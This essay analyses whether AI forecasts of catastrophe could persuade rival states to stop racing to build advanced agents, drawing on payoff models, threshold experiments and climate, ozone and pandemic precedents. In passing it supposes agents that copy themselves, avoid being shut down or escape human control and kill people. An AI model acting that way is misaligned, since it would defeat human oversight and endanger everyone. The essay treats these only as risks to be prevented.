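In a hypothetical game, two states each choose whether to hold back from advanced agents or race to build them. If both hold back, each gets 5 points. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −8. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one state races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that takes 100 points from each state. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a forecast of p could change the states' choices.

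| p | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 7 | −1 | −11 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | −8 | −18 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | −10 | −18 | −28 | 40% |

When p is 3%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (7 rather than 5) or races (−1 rather than −11), so both race and each gets −1. The same is true whenever p is below 5%. Above 5%, racing against a rival that holds back yields less than the 5 from also holding back, and the game becomes an assurance game.

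Let q be the probability a state gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is then the better choice if

5q + (−8 − 100p)(1 − q) ≥ (10 − 100p)q + (2 − 100p)(1 − q)

which simplifies to

q ≥ 10 / (100p + 5)

If a forecast raised both states' estimates of the risk from 3% to 10%, it would change the game between them but might not change what they do. Two states that were each 60% confident the other would hold back would still race. If the forecast raised their estimates to 20%, the same confidence would be enough for both to hold back. But no forecast is high enough to rule out a race, because a state that is certain its rival will race faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, and would rather not fall behind as well.

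Each state must also know that the other believes the forecast. If a state sees a 50% chance that its rival has dismissed the forecast and still thinks the risk is 3%, it can be at most 50% confident that the rival will hold back, which is too little at p = 10%. Governments might therefore gain more from publicly accepting a forecast than from the long private conversations that Bengio finds persuasive.

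The game assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer made both states careless and raised the risk from 10% to 25%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced (a payoff of −18, compared with −23 for racing). A forecast of how much danger each extra racer adds could then persuade a state to stop alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a more detailed model in which one state may be ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think that losing control of a superintelligence would do them little harm, both race. If they think it would do them enough harm, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Between these extremes, they often face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. But sometimes the leader pauses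 and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, a forecast that both states believed might stop only the leader.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly have reason to agree to a moratorium because losing control of AI is seen as increasingly harmful. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what defence ministries think. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

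People in a race may also pay less attention to danger than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, with a different maximum risk in each of three versions. Whether they chose unsafe development depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their attitude to it. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

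### When nobody knows where the danger begins

States would decide whether to race each time a new generation of AI came within reach, without knowing which generation would be too dangerous. Suppose each generation carried a 2% risk of catastrophe. States that looked only one generation ahead would race every time, even though the combined risk over ten generations would be about 18%. If they knew that the first nine generations were safe and the tenth carried the whole 18%, they would face an assurance game at the tenth, in which each state prefers to stop if its rival does. Each would then need only 43% confidence that its rival would stop in order to stop too.

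Scott Barrett of Columbia University developed a model of this problem for climate change. Countries can cut emissions cheaply up to a point and expensively beyond it. If their total cuts fall short of some threshold, every country suffers a catastrophic loss. When they know the threshold, and all the others are doing their share, a country that does slightly less causes the catastrophe. When they don't, doing slightly less saves money for certain and makes catastrophe only a little more likely, so everyone is tempted. In the model, countries can sustain enough cuts to be safe only if

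highest possible threshold − lowest possible threshold ≤ X / (c − b)

where X is the loss from catastrophe, c is the cost of one more expensive unit of cuts and b is the benefit that the country itself gets from that unit. Only the average size of X matters, so uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be should do no harm.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with a game played by 400 German students in groups of ten, without telling them it related to the climate. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

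With these prices, the model predicts that groups can cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is at most 15.8 chips wide. A student who withholds an expensive chip saves €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost is €0.75, so the student gains by withholding the chip.

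Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. Together, the two papers report these results:

| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
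| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the harm made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous. The students had a strong incentive to cooperate, since each would have gone home with €30 if their group had bought every chip and €16 if it had bought none.

The students who didn't know the threshold sounded more ambitious than those who did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they proposed an average of 166 chips per group and pledged 158, but bought only 77. About four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Among the students who knew their group needed 150, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

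Knowing about the danger still had some effect. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that groups facing no catastrophe bought 49 chips on average, so an uncertain threshold raised purchases by more than half. But both 2014 papers seem to reuse some of the 2012 groups, so their results for a known threshold and for the widest range do not independently confirm the 2012 results.

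### Warnings that arrive halfway

A predictor might narrow the range of possible thresholds only after a race had begun. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this kind of warning on 40 groups of six people in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player started with $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

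Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the $0–$240 range and got a surprise warning after five rounds. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 didn't help, and those groups had a 38% chance. Groups whose warning narrowed it to $108–$132 had a 61% chance, and their players gave significantly more in the second half. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 42% and 61% could have been luck.

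*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) describes a larger experiment on warnings that the threshold was also closer than people had thought. In it, 750 people played in 150 groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Some groups first learned that they would need between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that they would need 135 to 165, or 145 to 155.

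The warnings did not significantly change the share of groups that reached 150 tokens. It was 28% after the vaguer warning and 36% after the more precise one, compared with 28% among groups that had known from the start only that they would need between 100 and 200. Players gave more after a warning, but it came late. Groups had given roughly 60 tokens by then and could give at most 100 more, so they needed to give about 90 of those 100 to reach 150.

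Even groups that knew from the start exactly how much they had to give sometimes failed. All of them succeeded when they needed 100 tokens, half of what they had, but only 64% did when they needed 150. Players saw what everyone gave after each round, so secret cheating can't explain the failures. If restricting agents meant giving up most of what a country hoped to gain from AI, there might still be a substantial risk that states would cross the threshold, even with a perfect forecast of where it was.

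### Which uncertainty a predictor could reduce

States could learn where the danger begins by asking for the probability of catastrophe at each level of capability or computing power, instead of a single overall probability. The predictor might estimate, for instance, that agents trained with up to a certain amount of computation have almost no chance of escaping human control, and that the chance rises steeply above that amount.

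It could say this honestly only if the evidence supported it. Tests of whether agents can copy themselves or avoid being shut down might provide some evidence, but where nobody has any, a calibrated predictor has to give a wide range. The students cooperated only when the range extended no more than about 3% above and below its midpoint. For AI, even a forecast that narrowed the threshold to a tenfold range of computing power would be impressive. Better algorithms would also keep lowering the threshold, so a precise forecast might soon be out of date.

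Forecasts about the harm might be more useful than the experiments suggest. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't harm cooperation in the lab, partly because the average loss stayed at €15. In Barrett's model, doubling the average loss doubles the range of uncertainty about the threshold that cooperation can survive. If a predictor convinced states that losing control of an agent would mean extinction rather than an expensive accident, they might cooperate even if they were very unsure where the threshold was. Nobody has tested this with losses anywhere near that large, and governments may not weigh such losses in proportion to their size.

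States could also agree on a limit well below any plausible danger threshold and punish those that exceed it. MIRI's draft treaty does roughly this, setting its limit well below the computation used for GPT-4, which caused no catastrophe. Every state would then know exactly what would trigger punishment, even if the danger threshold remained unknown. Barrett and Dannenberg favour this kind of enforcement for the climate and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. A predictor could help states choose the limit, but they would have to enforce it themselves.

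### Information that speeds up a race

Some researchers have found that states can be safer when they know less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

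If two rivals each think losing is as bad as a disaster, and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give zero risk of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when each knows both. In that last case, a leader far in front can be careful and still win, but a leader only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which gives a 90% risk of disaster.

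Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. A state's chance of winning is

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

where k is capability minus safety for each state and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 30. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous than knowing only one's own if a small lead is decisive and the states are hostile enough. Otherwise it makes the race safer, because states often discover that they are too far apart for cutting corners to help.

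History suggests that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or start one. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik gave the United States accurate information about a close rival and started the space race.

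All of this concerns information about capability, so it doesn't imply that a shared forecast of catastrophe would make a race more dangerous. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* already know how their choices affect the risk. They also can't agree to stop, and no disaster in the model is worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so forecasts of harm could do little to help them.

A predictor good enough to forecast an AI catastrophe could probably also forecast which state was ahead in the race and by how much. An official with special access could ask it about the danger and then about their country's chance of winning if its developers skipped safety tests. Governments could agree to block such questions, but each would want the answers.

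Forecasts that a technology will work can also start a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists on both sides still published important results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take, and they spent vastly more on building one. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more inclined to race when confident that superintelligence is possible. A government warned that agents will soon be able to overpower humanity also learns that somebody will soon be able to build them.

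### A predictor built by a rival

A state has reason to doubt a frightening forecast from its rival's predictor. In the two-state game, each state gains from the other's restraint whether it holds back itself (13 points) or races (8 points). A government that secretly planned to race would therefore still want its rival to think that p was 20%. An honest government would publish the same forecast if it were true, so publication alone wouldn't show whether a government was honest.

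The rival could test the predictor with its own questions, including some whose answers only its scientists knew, such as the results of unpublished experiments. A predictor that did well would clearly be capable, but its answers about AI might still be distorted.

If two states built a predictor together, each would have less reason to suspect that someone had chosen the training data to favour the other. They would agree on the data, the starting assumptions and the code, and engineers from both would watch the training on machines that neither state controlled alone. Inspectors could confirm what went into the predictor much more easily than what it had learned, so they would still depend on arguments like LawZero's about what the training method produces.

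States that couldn't agree on a joint project might each build a predictor from the same published method. Each government would trust its own engineers more than foreign ones. If both predictors put the risk near 20%, each government would also have some reason to think the other had seen a similar number. But a flaw in the shared method might make both forecasts wrong, and if the forecasts differed, each government could believe whichever one suited it.

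Both arrangements would give each side a powerful predictor that it could turn into an agent. A joint project might limit this risk by keeping the only copy on guarded machines and letting governments send it questions. The governments would then need inspectors to confirm that nobody had taken a copy.

### Why a forecast cannot replace verification

A forecast of catastrophe helps a state estimate p, but the state also needs to know q, the probability that its rival will hold back. Two governments could fully trust the same predictor and still race because neither could check what the other was running in its data centres.

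Verification can change the game more than a forecast can. Suppose inspectors had an 80% chance of detecting a secret race early enough for the other state to catch up. Leaving out the risk of catastrophe, the average payoff from racing alone would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, less than the 5 from holding back. The game would be an assurance game even if p were zero. At p = 10%, a state would need only 15% confidence that its rival would hold back, down from 67% without inspectors. A forecast alone would have to put the risk at about 62% to have the same effect.

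Rivals that fear disaster can still keep racing if they can't verify that the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that a firm facing a high enough risk of disaster would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stopped. When firms can't reliably observe whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a moratorium could be unfeasible even when both states want one, because they lack ways to verify an agreement.

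A predictor could help inspectors by estimating the probability that a state was cheating. At p = 10%, a state would be just confident enough to hold back if the forecast put its rival's chance of cheating at 30%. But the forecast's accuracy would depend on evidence such as chip sales, electricity use and inspectors' reports. Without it, the predictor would have to rely mostly on how often states had broken similar agreements, which would be weak evidence of whether this rival was cheating.

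Inspectors would find it easier to check limits on large data centres than limits on algorithm research. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and need thousands of specialised chips, whereas a few researchers could improve an algorithm without leaving any visible trace. If better algorithms kept reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous agent, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller facilities, and each state could become less confident that the other was keeping the agreement, even while both were.

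## Climate change: accurate forecasts and slow action

Climate change is the obvious precedent for asking rival states to restrict something profitable because of a forecast. Governments have had good forecasts of global warming for decades and have formally approved many of them, yet emissions have kept rising. Here are three of the main warnings, each with the world's carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions from fossil fuels and cement that year. The figures before 2025 are approximate.

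| Year | Warning | CO₂ emitted (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | President Johnson's science advisers tell him that CO₂ from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000 | 11 |
| 1979 | The Charney report, for the US National Academy of Sciences, estimates that doubling the CO₂ in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C | 20 |
| 1990 | The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) predicts about 0.3°C of warming per decade if governments do little | 23 |
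| 2025 | (latest full year) | 38.4 |

The 2025 figure comes from the Global Carbon Budget, an annual count by researchers at more than 90 institutions, as reported in Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Emissions have more than tripled since Johnson's advisers wrote their report and grown by roughly two-thirds since the IPCC's first report.

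### How good the forecasts were

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it within the margin of error, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little. The projections' average skill score was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. The typical error was therefore roughly 31% as large as the error from predicting no warming.

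A climate projection is a conditional forecast, because it assumes a particular path of emissions. A model can get the climate right and still miss the temperature because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also worked out how much warming each model implied for a doubling of CO₂:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in "forcing" (the extra heat that people's emissions trap, in watts per square metre), and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. In an invented example, a model assumes that forcing will rise by 0.6 per decade and predicts 0.3°C of warming per decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.4 and the world warms by 0.2°C, so the prediction is 50% too high. But both pairs of numbers imply 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of CO₂, so the model had the climate's response right and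 its error came only from the assumed emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

The best-known example is a set of projections that James Hansen, a NASA scientist, presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible predicted about 54% too much warming, mostly because he overestimated future levels of methane and halocarbons in the air. (Governments later restricted some halocarbons to protect the ozone layer.) Once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for the lower levels, his model agreed with the observations.

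This method partly solves the problem that nobody can score a forecast for a policy governments didn't adopt. It works because warming rises roughly in proportion to forcing, so researchers can check a forecast for one emissions path against a similar path. It didn't work for another of Hansen's scenarios, in which drastic cuts kept forcing roughly constant after 2000, because that future was too different from the real one. A restriction on AI agents is also supposed to produce a very different future, and nobody knows a simple rule that links agents' capability to the chance of catastrophe.

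The early models were worse at predicting what people would do than how the climate would respond. Most overestimated how much CO₂ would build up in the atmosphere, and some projected that it would rise twice as fast as it did. A forecast of an AI catastrophe could be wrong about both what people will do and how AI will behave.

Officials who read the 1979 or 1990 report had almost none of this evidence. Even in 2019, Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it. The early warnings may have had little effect because nobody could yet show that the models worked, whereas a predictor would start with a record of thousands of forecasts. But emissions have still risen as the climate models' record has grown longer.

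ExxonMobil had accurate forecasts of global warming from its own scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes) examined 16 projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models they had built or run themselves. Depending on how one counts, 63% to 83% were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of independent researchers. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

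Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against such companies, but the projections come from the company's own documents and publications. Its managers didn't need an outside predictor to know what was likely to happen. They also had a strong reason not to act, since the company would have paid much of the cost of burning less oil while other people received most of the benefit. A government whose companies were making money from AI agents might likewise fail to act on its own predictor's forecasts.

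### A forecast that governments approve themselves

The IPCC is a UN body that reviews climate research but does none of its own. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists write reports that run to thousands of pages. Delegates from the 195 member governments then review each summary for policymakers with some of the authors and must approve every line by consensus. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that states usually don't question the result in UN climate talks.

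IPCC assessments are the closest thing to an official forecast that states have agreed not to dispute, and they have had some influence. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, they have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. They also contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C.

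Buck and colleagues think that the negotiation is part of what makes the IPCC's reports legitimate. An AI might summarise the research very well and still undermine that legitimacy. In one of the futures they imagine, people come to trust AI summaries more than human ones. Groups with an agenda then generate rival versions of the reports, and readers can choose the version whose conclusion they like. Rival predictors could likewise let readers choose the forecast they like.

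If governments that built a predictor together also had to approve its answers, any one of them could block a forecast it disliked.

Something like this may be happening at the IPCC now. *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that in October 2026, member governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next reports should appear. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and others want two of the three main volumes to come out in 2029, too late for a 2028 review of countries' progress. They say a tighter schedule would overburden reviewers and governments, and Kenya's representative told Reuters that a very quick process wouldn't be inclusive. In *Holding climate science hostage* (bianet, 2026), a long-time IPCC author instead accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to delay the science. *Suspended 65th session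 of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) says the governments are due to try again online in December.

Whatever their motives, states that have agreed not to dispute a forecast can still argue for years about when to publish it. If AI agents kept improving quickly, a delay like that could make a forecast about them useless.

### Why acceptance didn't lead to fast cuts

Most governments accepted the IPCC's findings, so the main explanations for slow action are about what each government stood to gain. For a single country deciding whether to cut its own emissions, the earlier cost-benefit rule becomes

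s × (p₀ − p₁) × L / (1 + r)ᵗ > C

where s is the country's share of the harm prevented, t is the number of years before the benefit arrives, and r is the rate at which the government discounts benefits for each year it has to wait. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of expected damage worldwide in 50 years' time. A country that would suffer 5% of the damage and discounts at 3% a year values the benefit at only $11 billion, so it doesn't adopt the policy. Scientists could double their forecast of the damage without changing that decision. (All these numbers are invented.)

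Cutting emissions takes a long time to produce benefits. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Even if the whole world stopped emitting for one government's term of office, voters would hardly notice the difference before the next election. That gave governments a reason to wait, though it may not be why they waited. Immediate costs seem to change energy policy quickly. When the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies in 2026, many countries turned to coal as a quick and cheap substitute, according to HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026).

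Countries can also free-ride, benefiting from other countries' cuts without making any. UNEP estimates that a country with 1% of the world's emissions would lower peak warming by about 0.001°C if it emitted nothing for five years, and it would pay the whole cost. Reuters links the IPCC deadlock to a dispute over how to share the burden among countries, as one would expect if governments were worried about free-riders. But HeadTopics reports that 40 countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Few governments would have made expensive cuts if each had considered only its own share of the benefit, although cheap clean energy may explain some of the 40 countries' cuts.

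The evidence that ExxonMobil spread doubt is strong. Supran and colleagues report that its internal documents overwhelmingly accepted human-caused warming, while most of the public communications by Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt. As late as 2013, another chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that the main causes of climate change were uncertain. It is much harder to say how far this slowed governments, because the study doesn't measure the effect on policy.

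Some officials still reject the forecasts, even though the models have been broadly right for decades. President Trump has called climate change a hoax, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement under him, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

Finally, cutting fossil fuels would cost a few companies and countries a lot, while everyone else would gain a little, so the losers have more reason to lobby. Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, says in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* that major producers such as the United States and Saudi Arabia must stop letting politics delay action. The states that want the IPCC to publish its reports later include big oil and gas exporters such as Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Iraq and Algeria. But they also include India, which imports most of its oil, so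 this is only weak evidence that the industry's interests explain the delay.

### What governments did do

Governments have taken some action in response to the forecasts. They signed a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, and many have since set net-zero emissions targets. Around the time of the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In UNEP's 2026 report, the projection for 2100 is 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

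Progress has not been steady. A year earlier, the projection based on pledges was 2.3–2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). It then rose because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised their figures for past emissions upwards.

Emissions are at least growing more slowly. According to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), total CO₂ emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. If they had kept growing at the old rate, they would now be about 15% higher. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. The researchers expect fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but they attribute the fall partly to the Iran conflict, and their margin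 of error includes a small rise.

Climate forecasts probably helped to reduce emissions. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies have reduced them. Governments subsidised solar and wind power when both were expensive, partly because of climate forecasts, and mass production then made them cheaper. Since 2015 both have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Many companies now build solar farms because they are cheap, regardless of climate forecasts. This fits Bengio's separate argument, that governments would give up less by restricting AI agents if a competitive safe AI existed, at least as well as it fits the idea that forecasts alone could persuade governments.

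The response is still much too small to meet the goal governments set themselves. UNEP now says that warming will exceed 1.5°C. To keep the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, countries must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. Partial action still helps because every fraction of a degree avoided reduces the harm. But an AI restriction that most states obeyed might achieve very little if a single unrestricted agent could cause a catastrophe.

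### Where AI is easier, and where it is harder

Restricting AI agents should be easier than cutting emissions in several respects:

- A handful of companies build the most capable agents, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. Governments could restrict those companies without changing how everybody heats their home.
- The companies need thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Many countries have coal, oil or gas. Better algorithms could erode this advantage.
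- The people making the decision would be among the victims. With climate change, the UN Secretary-General says in Daily Sabah, "those least responsible are suffering first and worst". An AI that escaped human control could kill ministers and executives along with everyone else, so each government would be protecting its own people and not just contributing to a global benefit. Discounting would also matter less. At 3% a year, a loss in 5 years counts for 86% of its full value, compared with 23% for a loss in 50 years. This helps only if officials expect the catastrophe to come soon.

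In other respects it looks harder:

- AI is developing much faster than the climate is changing. It took 36 years to get from the Charney report to the Paris Agreement, and the agents that worry Bengio may be only a few years away.
- Agents have military value. A country that replaces its coal plants with solar farms doesn't become easier to attack, but one that gives up advanced agents might.
- Climate scientists had more than a century of temperature records and well-tested physics. The world also warmed gradually, so they could check their models long before the worst damage. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a government that waited for one might get its first clear confirmation from the catastrophe itself.

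## Other warnings, heeded and unheeded

Governments agreed on an effective treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first warning. They responded much worse to warnings about pandemics, and acted slowly or only partly on warnings about dangerous virus research and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These cases may help show whether governments fail to act because they doubt a warning or because acting has too many downsides.

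| | Ozone | Pandemics | Virus research | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How certain was the warning? | Speculative in 1974, much firmer by 1986 | Very likely to come true one day, but with no date | In dispute throughout | Detailed, and more confident each month |
| Who gave it? | Two chemists, then scientific panels | A board of international experts | Some biologists | The American and British governments |
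| What would acting cost? | $21 billion for the United States | About $5 per person a year | Some research on diseases | Panic in Ukraine, lost trade and gas in Europe |
| Who would pay? | Chemical companies and their customers | Taxpayers | Scientists, and perhaps future patients | Ukrainians and European buyers of Russian gas |
| Was there a substitute? | Yes, and it improved | None needed | Perhaps computer models and safer experiments | Only costly ones, such as gas shipped from elsewhere |
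| What followed? | A 50% cut, then a phase-out | Few countries were ready in 2020 | An American funding ban in 2026 | Some weapons and sanctions, but little open preparation in Kyiv |

### Ozone

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from the sun. Three years earlier, researchers had estimated that losing 1% of this ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

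In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) describes how differently people reacted. An executive at DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told the US Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half anyway, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. European governments had the same research but mostly settled for voluntary codes. Britain, which earned a lot of foreign currency by exporting CFCs, was among the most reluctant.

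American enthusiasm then faded. In 1982, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. No model had predicted this "hole", and researchers disagreed about its cause. They were still studying it from aircraft when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and a NASA panel did not confirm CFCs as the main cause until 1988. But the negotiators had a large international review from 1986, which forecast that continued growth in CFCs would destroy much of the ozone layer, regardless of what was happening over Antarctica.

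The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted only to freeze them, so they agreed on a 50% cut by 1998. President Reagan's own officials had disagreed about whether to support any cut. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that "a major break" came when the President's economic advisers found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer far outweighed the costs. The economist Scott Barrett later published the EPA's estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars:

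| | Every country follows the protocol | Only the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |

With numbers like these, an official hardly needed to believe the forecast. Suppose the benefits would be as the EPA estimated if the theory was right and zero if it was wrong. Acting alone was then worthwhile if the probability that the theory was right was greater than

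21 / 1,373 ≈ 1.5%

If every country joined, a 0.6% chance that the theory was right was enough to justify the treaty, so an official could have supported it while being almost sure that the theory was wrong. The EPA counted deaths up to 2165, and Sunstein notes that it may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. But the EPA would have had to exaggerate the benefits of acting alone 65-fold for them not to exceed the costs.

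The United States therefore gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor even an assurance game. Other countries needed more encouragement. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund that started at $400 million helped them pay. Countries that broke the rules faced trade sanctions.

Substitutes helped too. In 1986, after American companies had made progress on safe replacements for CFCs, DuPont backed an international freeze. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had secretly developed the replacements and now wanted a market for them. Whatever DuPont's motives, the earlier ban on sprays had given American companies a reason to look for replacements and left them with less CFC business to lose. Britain's main producer later saw the same commercial opportunity, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase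 out CFCs completely by 2000. Emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals have since fallen by more than 95%.

Sunstein thinks that costs and benefits to the United States largely explain why it led on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Magraw questions this reliance on cost-benefit analysis in his reply, *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008). According to an editors' summary of the exchange (2008), he considers the method unreliable and thinks Sunstein plays down important differences between the two problems. Even so, the quality of the forecast can hardly explain why Britain and the United States responded differently in the late 1970s, since both had the same one.

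### Pandemics

In September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first report. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up this group of experts the year before. According to CEPI's *A World at Risk*, the Board warned that the world was not ready for a "fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people" and called for immediate action.

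No government could have done much in three months, so it would be unfair to judge them on this report alone. But the Board was repeating old advice. It had reviewed what expert panels recommended after the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, and found that governments had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all, in a passage reproduced in the Social Science in Humanitarian Action Platform's *A World at Risk*. The Board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards.

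Some governments had prepared. After Ebola, several helped to found CEPI, which pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. South Korea seems to have learned more from its own outbreak of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, than other countries learned from reports of outbreaks elsewhere. After that outbreak, in 2015, it changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly. By the end of February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day for COVID, while the United States was still struggling to supply working tests.

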